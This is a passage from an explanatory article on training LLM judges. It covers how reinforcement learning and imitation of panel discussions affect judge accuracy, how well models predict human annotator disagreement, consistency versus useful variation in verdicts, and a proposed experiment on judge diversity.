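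On RewardBench, the judge scored 89.5% after learning to imitate discussions and 91.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 94.5% for the real panel. Imitating independent evaluations combined by majority vote gave 88.5%, slightly less than imitating discussions. The gap between the two imitation methods was wider on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in content. There, imitating discussions gave 83.8% and imitating independent evaluations gave 78.6%.

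The simulated evaluators are less independent than the real ones, because the same model writes all of them and each can draw on what earlier ones wrote. Discarding discussions with wrong verdicts also removed cases in which a lone dissenter was right but failed to persuade the others. To measure variety, Qian and colleagues compared the three-character sequences that different evaluators used, which captures differences in wording better than differences in reasoning. They didn't compare variety before and after reinforcement learning.

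### Predicting how people would divide

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people would divide over whether a post is hate speech, what emotions it expresses, and which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. They tested 60 combinations of three reasoning settings, five model sizes, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of obtaining a prediction. They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with models built from the same base models but tuned on human feedback. The DeepSeek-R1 models' reasoning derives from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards for answers that a program can check.

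Let p be the share of people who give a particular one of two labels, and p̂ the model's prediction of that share. The first measure is the average of |p − p̂|, so lower is better. The second is the correlation between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂), which is high when the model predicts more disagreement on the questions that divide people more.

On questions where the minority view had at least a third of the labels, the R1 models made the closer predictions in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason in writing before answering, improved the predictions of the human-feedback models in 70% of comparisons. The table shows the average error on these divided questions when the prompt contained no examples.

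| Dataset | Human feedback, no written reasoning | Human feedback, chain-of-thought | R1 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotions | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotions | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The R1 models did worse than chain-of-thought on all five datasets but better than no written reasoning on four. When the prompt contained examples, the R1 models had the largest error on four datasets.

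This test favours cautious predictions. The minority share on these questions was always between a third and a half, so a model that answered 50% every time would have an error of at most 0.167, lower than any figure in the table. The R1 models may have made more extreme predictions and been no worse at identifying which questions divide people. The correlation measure tests that ability more directly. On a random sample of questions, the R1 models did better on it in 40% of comparisons, which was not a significant difference.

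Reinforcement learning also wasn't the only difference between the models. The smaller R1 models learned by imitating the largest one's outputs, and human-feedback tuning usually involves reinforcement learning too. The models' different training goals could still matter. When Ni and colleagues read a sample of cases where two large models disagreed, they found that the R1 model usually treated the labelling guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model took people's different backgrounds into account.

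The variation among a model's own samples was a poor guide to how much people disagreed. In 98% of comparisons on the divided questions, asking a model to state a percentage predicted people's answers more closely than counting its own answers over ten samples. A well-calibrated judge can also fail to show disagreement. If 60% of people prefer the first answer in every pair, a judge that predicts the majority's choice with 100% confidence has no calibration error, but its predictions don't show that the other 40% disagree.

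Training on the full spread of human labels is a more direct remedy, and *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges this way. Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on human labels, and its error was only 0.094 on the chatbot preferences that divided people. Such training requires labels from several people for each example, which most preference datasets lack.

### When variation is noise

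Some variation in a judge's verdicts isn't worth keeping. Clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin, so a judge that approves the combination in some samples is wrong in those samples. Verdicts that change with the order of the answers also carry no information about quality. Whitehouse and colleagues' J1 reward is meant to reduce this variation by rewarding a judge only when its verdict is correct in both orders. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models that reasoned before judging gave consistent verdicts in about 91% of bias tests, compared with 85% for models that didn't.

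Reinforcement learning can reduce a judge's inconsistency without making it give every case the same verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) used GRPO to train a judge so that its verdict on a whole set of rules would agree with its base model's verdicts on each rule. On new cases, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on whole rule sets but only 3.7% of those on single rules, and it still used every possible verdict. It also discussed each rule in more depth.

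A judge can be consistent without being good at finding flaws. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures a judge's stability by calling it five times on the same case and averaging the agreement over all ten pairs of verdicts. A judge that misses a dangerous drug interaction all five times scores 100%, while one that catches it three times scores 40%, even though the second judge is more useful to a developer who acts on any warning.

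Even when only one verdict is correct, critiques can usefully examine different things. If an answer recommends an antibiotic, one critique might check the dose, another the patient's allergies and a third the patient's other medicines, and the answer should fail if it has a serious error in any of these. Ideally, training would remove variation in the verdicts the judge reaches from the same evidence but preserve variation in what it checks. A verdict reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

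### The missing comparison

Researchers haven't yet directly measured how reinforcement learning on verdicts changes the range of flaws a judge finds. They could use the test proposed earlier, which samples many critiques from a judge and its base model and counts how many correctly explain a known flaw. Training would have improved single checks but worsened repeated ones if the judge found a larger share of flaws than its base model with one critique, but a smaller share with at least one of eight.

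A similar experiment could measure variety among judges. Researchers would train several base models on the same labels and test whether the flaws the models miss overlap more after training. Overlap might increase because every judge learns the same shortcut from the labels, such as preferring longer answers. The researchers would need to account for changes in accuracy, since judges that catch nearly every flaw have few misses that could overlap. If the base models caught flaws that none of the trained judges mentioned, a developer could keep a base model on the panel despite its lower accuracy.
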